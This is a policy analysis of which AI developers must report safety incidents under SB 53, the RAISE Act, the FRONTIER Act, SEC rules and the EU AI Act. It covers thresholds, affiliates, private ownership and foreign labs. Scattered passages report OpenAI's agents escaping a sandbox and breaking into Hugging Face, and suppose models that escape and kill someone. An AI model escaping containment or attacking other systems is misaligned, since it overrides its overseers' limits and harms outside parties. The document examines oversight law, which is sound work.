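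Those amendments also created the two tiers. According to the committee, better-resourced firms can bear stricter transparency duties, while every frontier developer should still meet a baseline that includes incident reporting. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million therefore released firms between those figures from the risk framework, but not from incident reporting. Narrowing the definition of an incident reduced the reporting duty much more than raising the threshold did.

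New York adopted the $500 million threshold in its March 2026 amendment. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the threshold replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" and so narrowed the group that owes the additional duties.

Both states use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing developer qualifies as large only after a delay. A company that earns $200 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Before then, it could release several models without publishing a risk framework, but it would still have to report incidents.

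### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The federal bill adds spending to the test and looks back over three years.

| Tier | Size test over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Incident reports within 72 hours; a public report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Risk framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
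| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar thresholds cover three years, so they are less demanding than they look. For the large tier, they average about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. A developer that earns $20 million and spends $400 million a year would reach $60 million and $1.2 billion over the period, which puts it in the large tier. Its annual revenue is a twenty-fifth of what California requires for the equivalent label.

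The test applies again on the first day of every month, so a developer can't wait for the end of a financial year. To prevent arguments about accounting, the U.S. House of Representatives' text counts money "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company treats the cost in its accounts or tax return. If a lab bought $1.5 billion of chips for training and spread the cost over five years, its accounts would show $300 million a year, but the bill would count the full $1.5 billion.

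What a cost is "attributable to" is still open to dispute. Many developers use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, and the bill's list does not include serving customers. A developer close to $1 billion could assign more of its chip costs to serving customers and stay below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave out much of their work if the rules ignore abandoned branches and count only complete training runs. The bill's wording seems broad enough to include failed experiments, since they are part of development.

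### Revenue, spending, or both

The FRONTIER Act developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated about seven weeks earlier. The draft measured size by revenue alone, so a well-funded lab with no revenue could train a frontier model and have no obligations. The FRONTIER Act fixed this for incident reporting by removing the size test. Its upper tiers cover only developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a new spending threshold.

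The AI Kill Switch Act also covers only developers that meet both parts of its test. Anthropic favours a test that a developer can meet through either high revenue or high spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would drop the revenue test. Their sample statute covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

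The table applies these approaches to four invented firms, each of which has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The subsidiary's parent owns it directly and does no AI development. None of the firms plans to spend more this year than last. One row keeps the FRONTIER Act's figures for the large tier but requires a firm to pass only one of them, to isolate the effect of an either-or test.

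| | Large seller | Lab without revenue | Growing lab | Subsidiary of a rich parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $20 billion | None | $300 million | None; parent $40 billion |
| Revenue over 36 months | $35 billion | None | $450 million | None; parent $110 billion |
| AI spending last year | $15 billion | $1.2 billion | $500 million | $600 million |
| AI spending over 36 months | $30 billion | $2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
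| Incident reporting: SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue alone, above $500 million a year (further state duties) | Yes | No | No | Yes, through the parent |
| Revenue alone, above $100 million a year (earlier SB 53) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through the parent |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Yes | No | No | No |
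| FRONTIER Act's large-tier figures with an either-or test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If a law used revenue alone to decide who reports incidents, as the Great American AI Act draft did, developers with a "No" in the revenue rows would not have to report. The lab without revenue would be exempt at any threshold. The growing lab would be exempt at a threshold of $500 million but not at $100 million, although its model poses the same danger in both cases.

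### Labs without revenue

Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab without revenue stays outside the large tier however much it spends, because it fails the $50 million revenue test. Even if the hypothetical lab spent $20 billion instead of $2 billion, it would only have to report incidents and publish a report with each model it released. It would not need a risk framework or an annual audit. It also would not have to register with the Commerce Department, so the government might first learn that the lab was a frontier developer when it reported an incident.

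Critics of revenue tests usually have Safe Superintelligence in mind. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 to build an AI far more capable than people, with no plan to sell other products first. Investors have valued it at $32 billion. It has published very little about its work, and outsiders can't tell whether it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. If it has, it must already report safety incidents to California. Otherwise, none of these American duties applies to it yet, whatever its revenue.

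Money that such a lab raises from investors is not revenue in the ordinary sense, but interest on that money is harder to classify. A lab that keeps $2 billion on deposit at 4% earns $80 million a year, enough to pass the FRONTIER Act's revenue test in under eight months. Accountants usually report interest separately from sales, but the bill's definitions do not explain whether "gross revenues" includes it. If it does, a lab could owe an annual audit just because it had not yet spent its investors' money, which would be an odd result.

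An either-or test would remove the problem and would bring in very few firms with modest revenue and spending. Although $50 million over three years is a low threshold, the compute threshold excludes nearly all such firms, because a firm that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has probably spent around $100 million on computing for that model alone.

### Adding up a corporate group

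Without a rule on affiliates, a large company could stay below a revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary that has no sales. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prevent this by adding together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates. SB 53's definitions, as reproduced by CounselStack, describe an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly. For example, if a parent company had $40 billion in revenue, a subsidiary with none would have to count the parent's $40 billion.

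In New York, the controller can also be an individual, because the act's definition of "person" includes individuals. If someone owns both a frontier lab with no sales and a supermarket chain with $2 billion in revenue, the two businesses are under common control. The lab is therefore a large frontier developer, even though neither business owns the other.

The FRONTIER Act's wording is different and probably mistaken. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is controlled by it or shares a controller with it "through such intermediary". It omits the words "directly or indirectly". Read literally, it covers a grandparent company, which controls the lab through a company in between, but not a parent that owns the lab directly.

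The invented subsidiary's tier depends on how its parent owns it. The lab's own spending of $1.5 billion passes the spending test. If the parent owns it through a holding company, the parent's revenue counts and the lab falls in the large tier. Under the literal reading, a lab the parent owns directly has no revenue to count, so it avoids the audit and registration. A group could therefore move a lab out of the large tier by removing a holding company, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended.

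A court might well reject that reading, because the clause is evidently meant to count groups as a whole and "affiliate" ordinarily includes a direct parent. But American judges often follow a law's literal wording, particularly when heavy penalties are at stake. Trahan is already rewriting the bill, so she could copy the phrase from the state laws. The flaw doesn't affect incident reporting, which has no size test.

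Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider the objection that a developer might divide its research budget among several companies so that none passes the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to disregard such divisions. For example, banking regulators use common control tests, and labour law can treat several linked companies as one employer. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since so few firms work at the frontier.

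Counting the whole group's revenue works better for a single corporate group than for a joint venture. If four companies each own a quarter of a lab and none can direct it alone, the lab may have no controlling parent under any of these definitions of control. Only the lab's own revenue would then count, even if its four owners earned $100 billion between them. Large investors with minority stakes raise the same problem.

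### Universities and non-profits

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they carry out academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that the state and several of its universities support. A New York university that sold access to a frontier model would probably lose the exemption for that activity. A Massachusetts university whose model operated in New York would not be exempt, even for pure research.

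SB 53's definitions and reporting section contain no academic exception, although a public university might dispute that it is a "person" under the law. The question could matter in practice because SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that the state would prefer to place within the University of California. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer covers any "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce and does not exclude universities.

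Training costs currently keep nearly all universities below 10²⁶ operations. If that changes, New York's exemption will be broader than necessary. Academic freedom is a reasonable ground for sparing researchers an annual audit or a published risk framework, but it is a weak reason to excuse a university from telling the state that its model has escaped and hurt someone.

Non-profit status alone does not exempt a developer from the duty to report. New York's definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which includes charities and foundations. This is sensible, as OpenAI began as a non-profit and still has a non-profit foundation in its corporate structure. An exemption would also give developers a reason to rearrange their ownership.

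Revenue tests may treat non-profits more strictly than start-ups. American non-profits normally record donations as revenue, but companies do not record money from selling shares as revenue. A non-profit lab that received $600 million in donations last year could therefore count as a large frontier developer in California, while a start-up that raised $600 million from investors would not, even if the two labs had identical budgets and models.

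### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think legislators have been regulating the wrong thing and should instead choose developers mainly by the characteristics of the company, then regulate its activities as a whole. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in one part of a firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), similarly suggests a "macroprudential" approach, which means monitoring the largest firms because of their effect on the whole system.

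They argue, partly on practical grounds, that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, and that a legislator without technical training can follow a firm's spending more easily than its training methods. It also gets harder each year to decide what compute to count, such as whether to include failed runs or a released model that keeps learning from its users. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. That is a serious objection to the capability thresholds in Moran's bill, at least if developers run the tests themselves.

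They also argue that some dangers are not tied to any one model. Thieves might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a lab's security systems. Many small models working together might also cause harm that none could cause alone.

The American incident reporting duties apply to frontier models, even at the largest companies. If a company has one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and another trained with 5 × 10²⁵, and the smaller one escapes and kills someone, SB 53 encourages the company to report it but does not require it to. The company would not have to report theft of a training method either, because the definition of an incident refers to theft of the model's parameters. An entity-based duty could cover both events.

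The proposal's weakness is that it leaves out dangerous developers that spend less. In the table, a test of $1 billion a year misses the growing lab and the subsidiary, both of which have frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer for regulating those firms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that entity-based rules work badly for open-weight models and scattered development, where no single organisation is responsible. It treats such rules as a foundation for other rules, not a substitute for them.

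A threshold based on user numbers can also miss developers. A draft statute by Ball includes a threshold of 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year and totaled across affiliates. This would identify widely used services, but it would not count any users for a model that a lab kept for internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, which seems the best fit for incident reporting. Training one model above a compute threshold would bring a developer under the law, and its duties would then extend to everything it did. Applied to SB 53, the hybrid would require the current frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models too, without adding any new firms.

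### Whether small developers should report

The usual argument for a minimum size is that legal duties burden small firms more, because they have fewer lawyers and less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold protects start-ups, avoids pushing the market towards a few large companies and lets government focus its scarce expert staff on the firms that matter most. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens.

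The business groups that wanted SB 53 amended put the opposite view most clearly. They argued that the bill should cover developers based on the risk of their models, not their size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who caution against general thresholds based on company size because these can miss small but important developers and bring in huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A compute threshold already leaves out companies that are only experimenting, and requiring reports from every developer above it avoids missing the small but important ones.

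The burden argument is also weak for this duty, since the required report is so short. If preparing one takes 160 hours of staff time at $300 an hour, it costs $48,000, which is less than 0.05% of the roughly $100 million that the firm probably spent on computing to train the model. A size floor makes much more sense for an annual audit, which every covered firm has to pay for even if nothing has gone wrong.

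Small developers would also not overwhelm the authority at the present threshold. If there are 200 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2030, as analysts have projected, and each leads to one report a year, officials would receive about four reports a week.

Penalties are a better reason to worry about small firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report that arrives 30 days late could cost up to $30 million, which is a tenth of the growing lab's annual revenue but less than 0.2 per cent of the large seller's. Congress could keep the duty for both and set a lower maximum penalty for smaller developers. California and New York could adopt the same lower maximum, since their acts currently set no civil penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report.

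## Privately held developers

Securities law is a poor basis for an AI incident reporting duty because it covers the wrong companies and is concerned with losses to shareholders. It requires companies listed on a stock exchange to tell investors about serious problems, but most private companies have no such obligation. If legislators limited AI incident reporting to listed companies, privately held developers would not have to report.

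### What securities law requires after a breach

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell American investors. Since 2023, it has required them to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that a company must publicly describe an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

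Only companies that file reports with the SEC have this duty. Most of them are listed, but an unlisted company may also have to file once it has more than $10 million in assets and about 2,000 registered shareholders. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so neither had to file a Form 8-K.

Even if OpenAI had been listed, it might not have had to file one. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. What happened to Hugging Face fits that definition well. OpenAI could have argued that its agents endangered another company's systems rather than its own, although their escape from the sandbox arguably compromised OpenAI's systems too.

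OpenAI would then have had to judge whether the incident mattered to investors. For a company of this size, the direct cost of such a breach is tiny. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A $10 million loss would be about 0.06% of that. A company might still judge such a breach material, because investors also care about lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. But harm to outsiders counts only as far as it affects the company's value.

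The four-day deadline is also loose, because it starts only after the company decides that an incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay". If OpenAI had judged the incident material on Monday 20 July, when it traced the agents to itself, a filing would have been due on Friday 24 July, a day after the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have run out. If its lawyers had reasonably needed three weeks to decide, the filing would have been due on 14 August.

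The table compares the SEC's form with the FRONTIER Act for four events at an American developer of a frontier model.

| Event | Form 8-K, listed developer | Form 8-K, private developer | FRONTIER Act report, any frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and cause small losses | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Thieves copy the model's parameters | Almost certainly | No | Yes |
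| Thieves copy customers' payment details | If material | No | No |
| A model escapes its sandbox and causes no loss | Probably not | No | Probably |

Foreign companies with shares trading in New York usually file a different form, the 6-K. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they must furnish information about material cyber incidents that they make public or must disclose abroad to an exchange or shareholders. If a company's home country requires no disclosure and the company does not make the incident public, the SEC receives no information about it.

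Form 8-K is also public. The US Attorney General can delay a filing if immediate disclosure would pose a risk, but a safety authority gets no confidential early warning from the form. An authority dealing with an escaped model would often want the facts before attackers and journalists have them.

The SEC could add an item on AI safety incidents, but it would apply only to companies that file with the SEC. The agency is also under pressure to require less disclosure. In 2025, business and consumer groups responded to a petition to rescind the cyber incident requirements in both forms (the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*). The requirements appear to have survived so far. In May 2026 the SEC proposed repealing its climate disclosure rules, arguing that disclosure should have "materiality as the North Star" and should not in practice dictate corporate behaviour (Newsfile's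 *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026)). An agency with this view is unlikely to require reports about dangers to the public that do not affect share prices.

### Which developers are private

Two of the leading American developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, which KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) calls a "rocketry and AI company", listed in June. It owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for a public offering, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

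OpenAI remains private. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing because of concerns about AI safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). OpenAI could therefore go public before any federal reporting law takes effect.

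| Developer | Ownership in December 2026 | SEC form for a material cyber incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private | None |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | 8-K |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | 8-K, filed by SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | 8-K, filed by Alphabet |
| Meta | Listed | 8-K |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | 6-K |
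| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | None |
| DeepSeek | Private, as far as is publicly known | None |

A reporting duty in American securities law would miss some listed developers as well as private ones. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, have public shareholders and publish accounts, but they are listed in Hong Kong and answer to its exchange and securities regulator. The duty would cover Alibaba but not Zhipu or MiniMax, for reasons unrelated to their models.

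### Coverage that changes with each share sale

If a reporting duty had applied only to companies listed on an American stock exchange, it would have covered Google and Meta on 1 May 2026, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. By 1 December it would also have covered xAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic's models did not become more dangerous when its shares started trading. It would still not have covered OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack.

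A buyout can end a reporting duty that applies only to listed companies. Twitter left the New York Stock Exchange when Elon Musk bought it in 2022. It later merged with xAI, which SpaceX then acquired, and the business returned to the stock market as part of SpaceX in June 2026. The duty would have lapsed for nearly four years because the business's ownership changed.

A reporting duty that began on the first day of trading would also give developers a reason to stay private. According to Yeniçağ, Altman already worries that investors' short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety. The duty would add to the burden of listing, and a developer with generous private backers could avoid it indefinitely.

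The American AI laws and bills avoid the problem by placing the duty on the "person" or "entity" that trains a frontier model, regardless of who owns the developer. Under California's SB 53, Anthropic's listing did not change its duty to report. A buyout of OpenAI's shares would not change OpenAI's duty either, because the company that trained the models would still exist and own them.

A sale of the model itself is a harder case. Suppose a private company buys a frontier model's parameters and code from a bankrupt developer, runs the model on its own machines and trains nothing. The buyer has not "trained, or initiated the training of" the model, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer under the federal bill. The seller did train the model, but could say that it no longer owns it. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires large developers to update their registration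 when they transfer ownership of a model, so the drafters knew that models can change hands. An early version of New York's RAISE Act treated a buyer of all the rights in a model as its developer, and Congress could cover such buyers by adding a similar sentence.

### Duties that already bind private firms

Reporting duties in other industries rarely depend on whether a company is publicly traded. A family-owned drug maker, for example, has to report dangerous side effects just as a listed one does. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American fields, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, dams and rail, and found that where companies must report to government, a regulator usually receives the reports.

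The closest precedent in subject matter concerns automated vehicles. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, used its power to investigate defects to issue a standing order to more than 100 named manufacturers and operators, many of them private. The order required them to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within one day at first, and within five days after a 2025 amendment. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, was private when it received the order and had the same duty after it went public later that year.

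Naming companies in an order leaves no doubt about who is covered, but a new company has no duty until the regulator notices it and sends it the order. That is tolerable for vehicles, which need permits in many states and are visible on public roads. An AI lab can train a model without anyone outside knowing, so a list would work best alongside a general definition, with the regulator using the list to notify known developers that they are covered.

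Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers every manufacturer, distributor and retailer of a consumer product, from a one-person toy importer to a listed manufacturer. Each must inform the regulator immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the regulator's rules, "immediately" means within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty begins with reasonable suspicion, before anyone has proved a defect, as Arnold and Llerena think an AI reporting duty should. The act probably does not cover most AI models themselves, because a consumer product has to be an "article".

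The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law, comes closest to covering AI labs already. It requires covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and leaves CISA to define who is covered. The agency's 2024 proposal included any organisation in one of 16 critical sectors that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business, plus some smaller ones. The sectors include information technology but not AI, so a large lab that sells software would probably have been covered, while a lab with few staff and no sales might not have been. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and postponed it to 2026, so the proposal is only a guide to which labs the rule will cover.

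Even if that law covered every AI lab, it would leave the main gap open, because it requires the victim of a cyber incident to report it. In the July incident, that would have been Hugging Face. The law would work well if thieves stole a lab's model, since the lab would be the victim, but a lab would not have to report an attack by its model on somebody else.

The federal government has also briefly required reports from AI developers regardless of their ownership. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to require any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations to provide information about it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order did not specifically require incident reports, but it shows that private ownership did not prevent the government from requiring information from developers.

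### Naming the owners

The FRONTIER Act applies the same incident reporting rules to private and listed companies, but private companies must disclose more about their owners when they register. Before a large frontier developer may develop or operate a frontier model, it must file a statement with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that names its main owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5%, or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed, the statement must name only current owners of at least 50%.

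Anthropic, for example, would have had to name Amazon and Google if the bill had been law in October, and probably also FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, which sold a stake of about 8% in 2024. After its listing, Anthropic would have had to name none of them. At the offer price of $83 a share, The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding, and the stakes of Amazon and Google at more than $100 billion each. Each company therefore owns roughly 9% or more of Anthropic, or at least about 7% counting all the shares that Anthropic may still have to issue.

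The founders' position is less clear because the bill does not define an "interest." Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes. If an "interest" means voting power, that company would appear in the statement. If it means a share of Anthropic's value, one share among billions is negligible.

A higher threshold for listed companies has some justification because the government can already identify many of their large investors. Anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a company listed in the United States generally has to disclose this through the SEC. No comparable public record exists for most private companies, and the federal register of beneficial owners stopped applying to American companies in March 2025. However, the SEC's rule does not cover non-voting shares, so a large investor without votes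 could stop being disclosed when a lab lists. Using 5% for both listed and private companies would be simpler, and a listed company could meet most of the requirement by copying from existing filings.

The clause is also ambiguous about subsidiaries. xAI is closely held because SpaceX owns it, but its ultimate parent is listed, so both tests seem to apply. Under either one, xAI would have to name SpaceX. It might also have to name a person who owned 20% of SpaceX, depending on which test prevails and whether owning part of a parent counts as beneficially owning the subsidiary. Investment funds raise the same question about indirect ownership. If a fund owns 8% of a lab and a foreign government supplied 75% of the fund's money, the government's indirect share is 6%, but the bill leaves unclear whether the lab has to name the government.

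These names could help an authority that receives an incident report determine whether a foreign state has influence over the lab, which other companies might hold copies of the model, and whose revenue to count when deciding the developer's tier. But the most secretive labs may escape the requirement, because a lab without revenue does not have to register. Requiring the ownership statement from all frontier developers would fix this and add little work, since a private lab knows who its main investors are.

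New York also requires large frontier developers to file ownership information with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Because the state and the federal bill define "large" differently, a lab that earned $300 million last year could have to name its owners under the federal bill but not in New York. Neither rule would cover a lab with no revenue and no rich affiliate.

The federal penalty for failing to register or for filing false information is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A small start-up would notice that expense, but a lab with billions in private funding could choose to pay it to keep an investor's name secret.

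### Trade secrets, investors and leaks

Private companies have chosen not to publish their affairs, and some have good reasons. An incident report might reveal that an unannounced model exists, how the lab tests it, or which safeguard failed. A leak during a funding round could cost the company money even if the incident turned out to be minor. Investors may also want privacy, particularly funds that do not want rivals to see their strategy and individuals who fear harassment.

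A developer can report the few facts that the FRONTIER Act requires without describing its training methods. But the Under Secretary may require more by regulation, and investigators will want more. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs, reconstructions of what the agents did and root cause analyses. These records could expose trade secrets.

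The bill's main protection is that only officials with a "specific need to know" may see incident reports. The Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress may include only anonymised and combined information about incidents. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from documents they must publish, such as reports on new models, but they must explain each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

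These protections have gaps. State attorneys general may opt in to receive the incident reports, and those who do may also sue developers for violations. Each additional office that holds a copy could leak it, and its staff may have an interest in using it against the developer. Anonymising reports also does little to protect developers when only a handful of companies are covered. A yearly report that mentioned one loss of control during a hacking test would identify OpenAI to anyone who had seen news coverage of the incident.

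It is also unclear whether investors' names could be made public. The Under Secretary must publish a list of the developers that have registered, "excluding the contact information". Because this is the only exclusion, someone could argue that the rest of the statement, including the owners' names, can be published, though Congress may have meant to list only the developers' names. If Congress wants the owners' names only for official use, it should add a few words saying so.

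Older reporting laws offer stronger models for protecting companies that report. The Consumer Product Safety Act generally forbids the regulator to publish what a company reports under section 15(b) unless the regulator has begun a formal case, the two sides have settled, the company agrees, or public health and safety requires it. The 2022 cyber incident law exempts reports from federal freedom of information requests and bars agencies from regulating a company based on information obtained solely through its report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no explicit public records exemption, although the general federal exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of what a lab submits.

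Developers cannot learn from another company's incident if it is kept confidential. NHTSA publishes crash data but lets companies claim confidentiality for some details, including the written account of the crash, and Tesla has done this so widely that outsiders often cannot tell what went wrong. Wei and Heim distinguish information about security weaknesses, which attackers can use, from information about safety hazards, which others need to avoid the same accident. If agents escaped a sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, an AI authority could tell other developers at once that agents had escaped that kind of sandbox, but keep the flaw secret until someone had repaired it.

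Who receives the report also affects how candid developers are. Wei and Heim's leading example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary channel that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. People have less to fear in reporting to NASA because it does not regulate airlines and can guarantee their anonymity. Wei and Heim note that few systems succeed at both encouraging learning and punishing wrongdoing. A mandatory duty needs penalties for failing to report, so an AI authority cannot copy NASA's approach entirely. It could receive the short compulsory notice itself and let a separate body collect the detailed technical account, with a ban on passing that account to prosecutors or state attorneys general.

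## Reaching foreign developers through market access and local harm

A government can easily apply a reporting duty to a developer whose offices, staff and computers are in its territory. But most countries have no frontier developer, so a duty there achieves little unless it covers foreign firms. To cover them, the law needs a jurisdictional hook, meaning a connection between the firm and the territory that makes the law apply. The EU AI Act uses market access, so a foreign developer has to report because it has supplied its model in the EU. The main alternative is an effects hook, under which a law applies because harm has occurred in the territory, wherever the developer works and whatever it sells.

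### The EU's duty, article by article

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that this requires supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it.

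Under Articles 51 and 52, a model is classified as having systemic risk through the compute presumption or because the European Commission designates it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The extra duties apply from the time the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's case for an exemption, they end when it informs the provider; if it rejects the case, they continue. A provider that contests the classification of a released model in March and has a serious incident in April should therefore report the incident without waiting for the decision.

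Article 55 requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that the Commission uses the definition of a serious incident that Article 3(49) sets out for AI systems. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law.

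The article requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does set deadlines. According to METR's summary, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's parameters, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

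OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not, so it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that if a duty has no stated period, there is no point at which a developer breaches it. That seems too strong, since a regulator could surely call a three-month delay undue. But if Meta reported a cyber breach after ten days, the Commission would find it much harder to argue that the report was late than it would with a signatory, which had promised to report within five.

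### A foreign lab that sells access online

A foreign lab that lets people in the EU use its model through a website or a programming interface has placed the model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list both routes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reports that the guidelines also list mobile apps, cloud services and copies installed on a customer's own machines. The lab doesn't need a European office, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. An official can prove that the model is on the EU market by opening an account in Brussels.

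A foreign lab can also be covered by the EU's AI Act without dealing directly with anyone in Europe. Suppose a Korean lab supplies its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Korean lab is generally still the model's provider, so it must file any incident reports the Act requires. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

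Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. A serious incident in early 2027 could therefore be reportable if it involved a lab's newest model but not if it involved a 2024 model that many customers still used.

### A foreign lab that only publishes weights

Publishing a model's parameters, or weights, in a public repository also counts under the guidelines, even if another company hosts the files. The Singaporean company imagined earlier, which earns nothing from its model and posts the weights online, would therefore probably be a provider in the EU. It might argue that a free release is not a commercial activity, but that argument would be weak for a company because the definition expressly includes free supply. A university or a hobbyist could make it more plausibly.

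The Act's open-source exemption does not remove the duty to report incidents. It frees providers of freely licensed models from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, provided they publish the weights and do not make money from the model. The European Commission states that models with systemic risk do not qualify, so their providers must meet every duty, including incident reporting. Providers of smaller models can qualify, but they have no duty to report incidents in the first place.

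Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model from 2024, is above the EU threshold, but because the model is older, Meta does not have to report serious incidents with it until August 2027. The developer of a new open-weight model of the same size would have to comply from the day of release.

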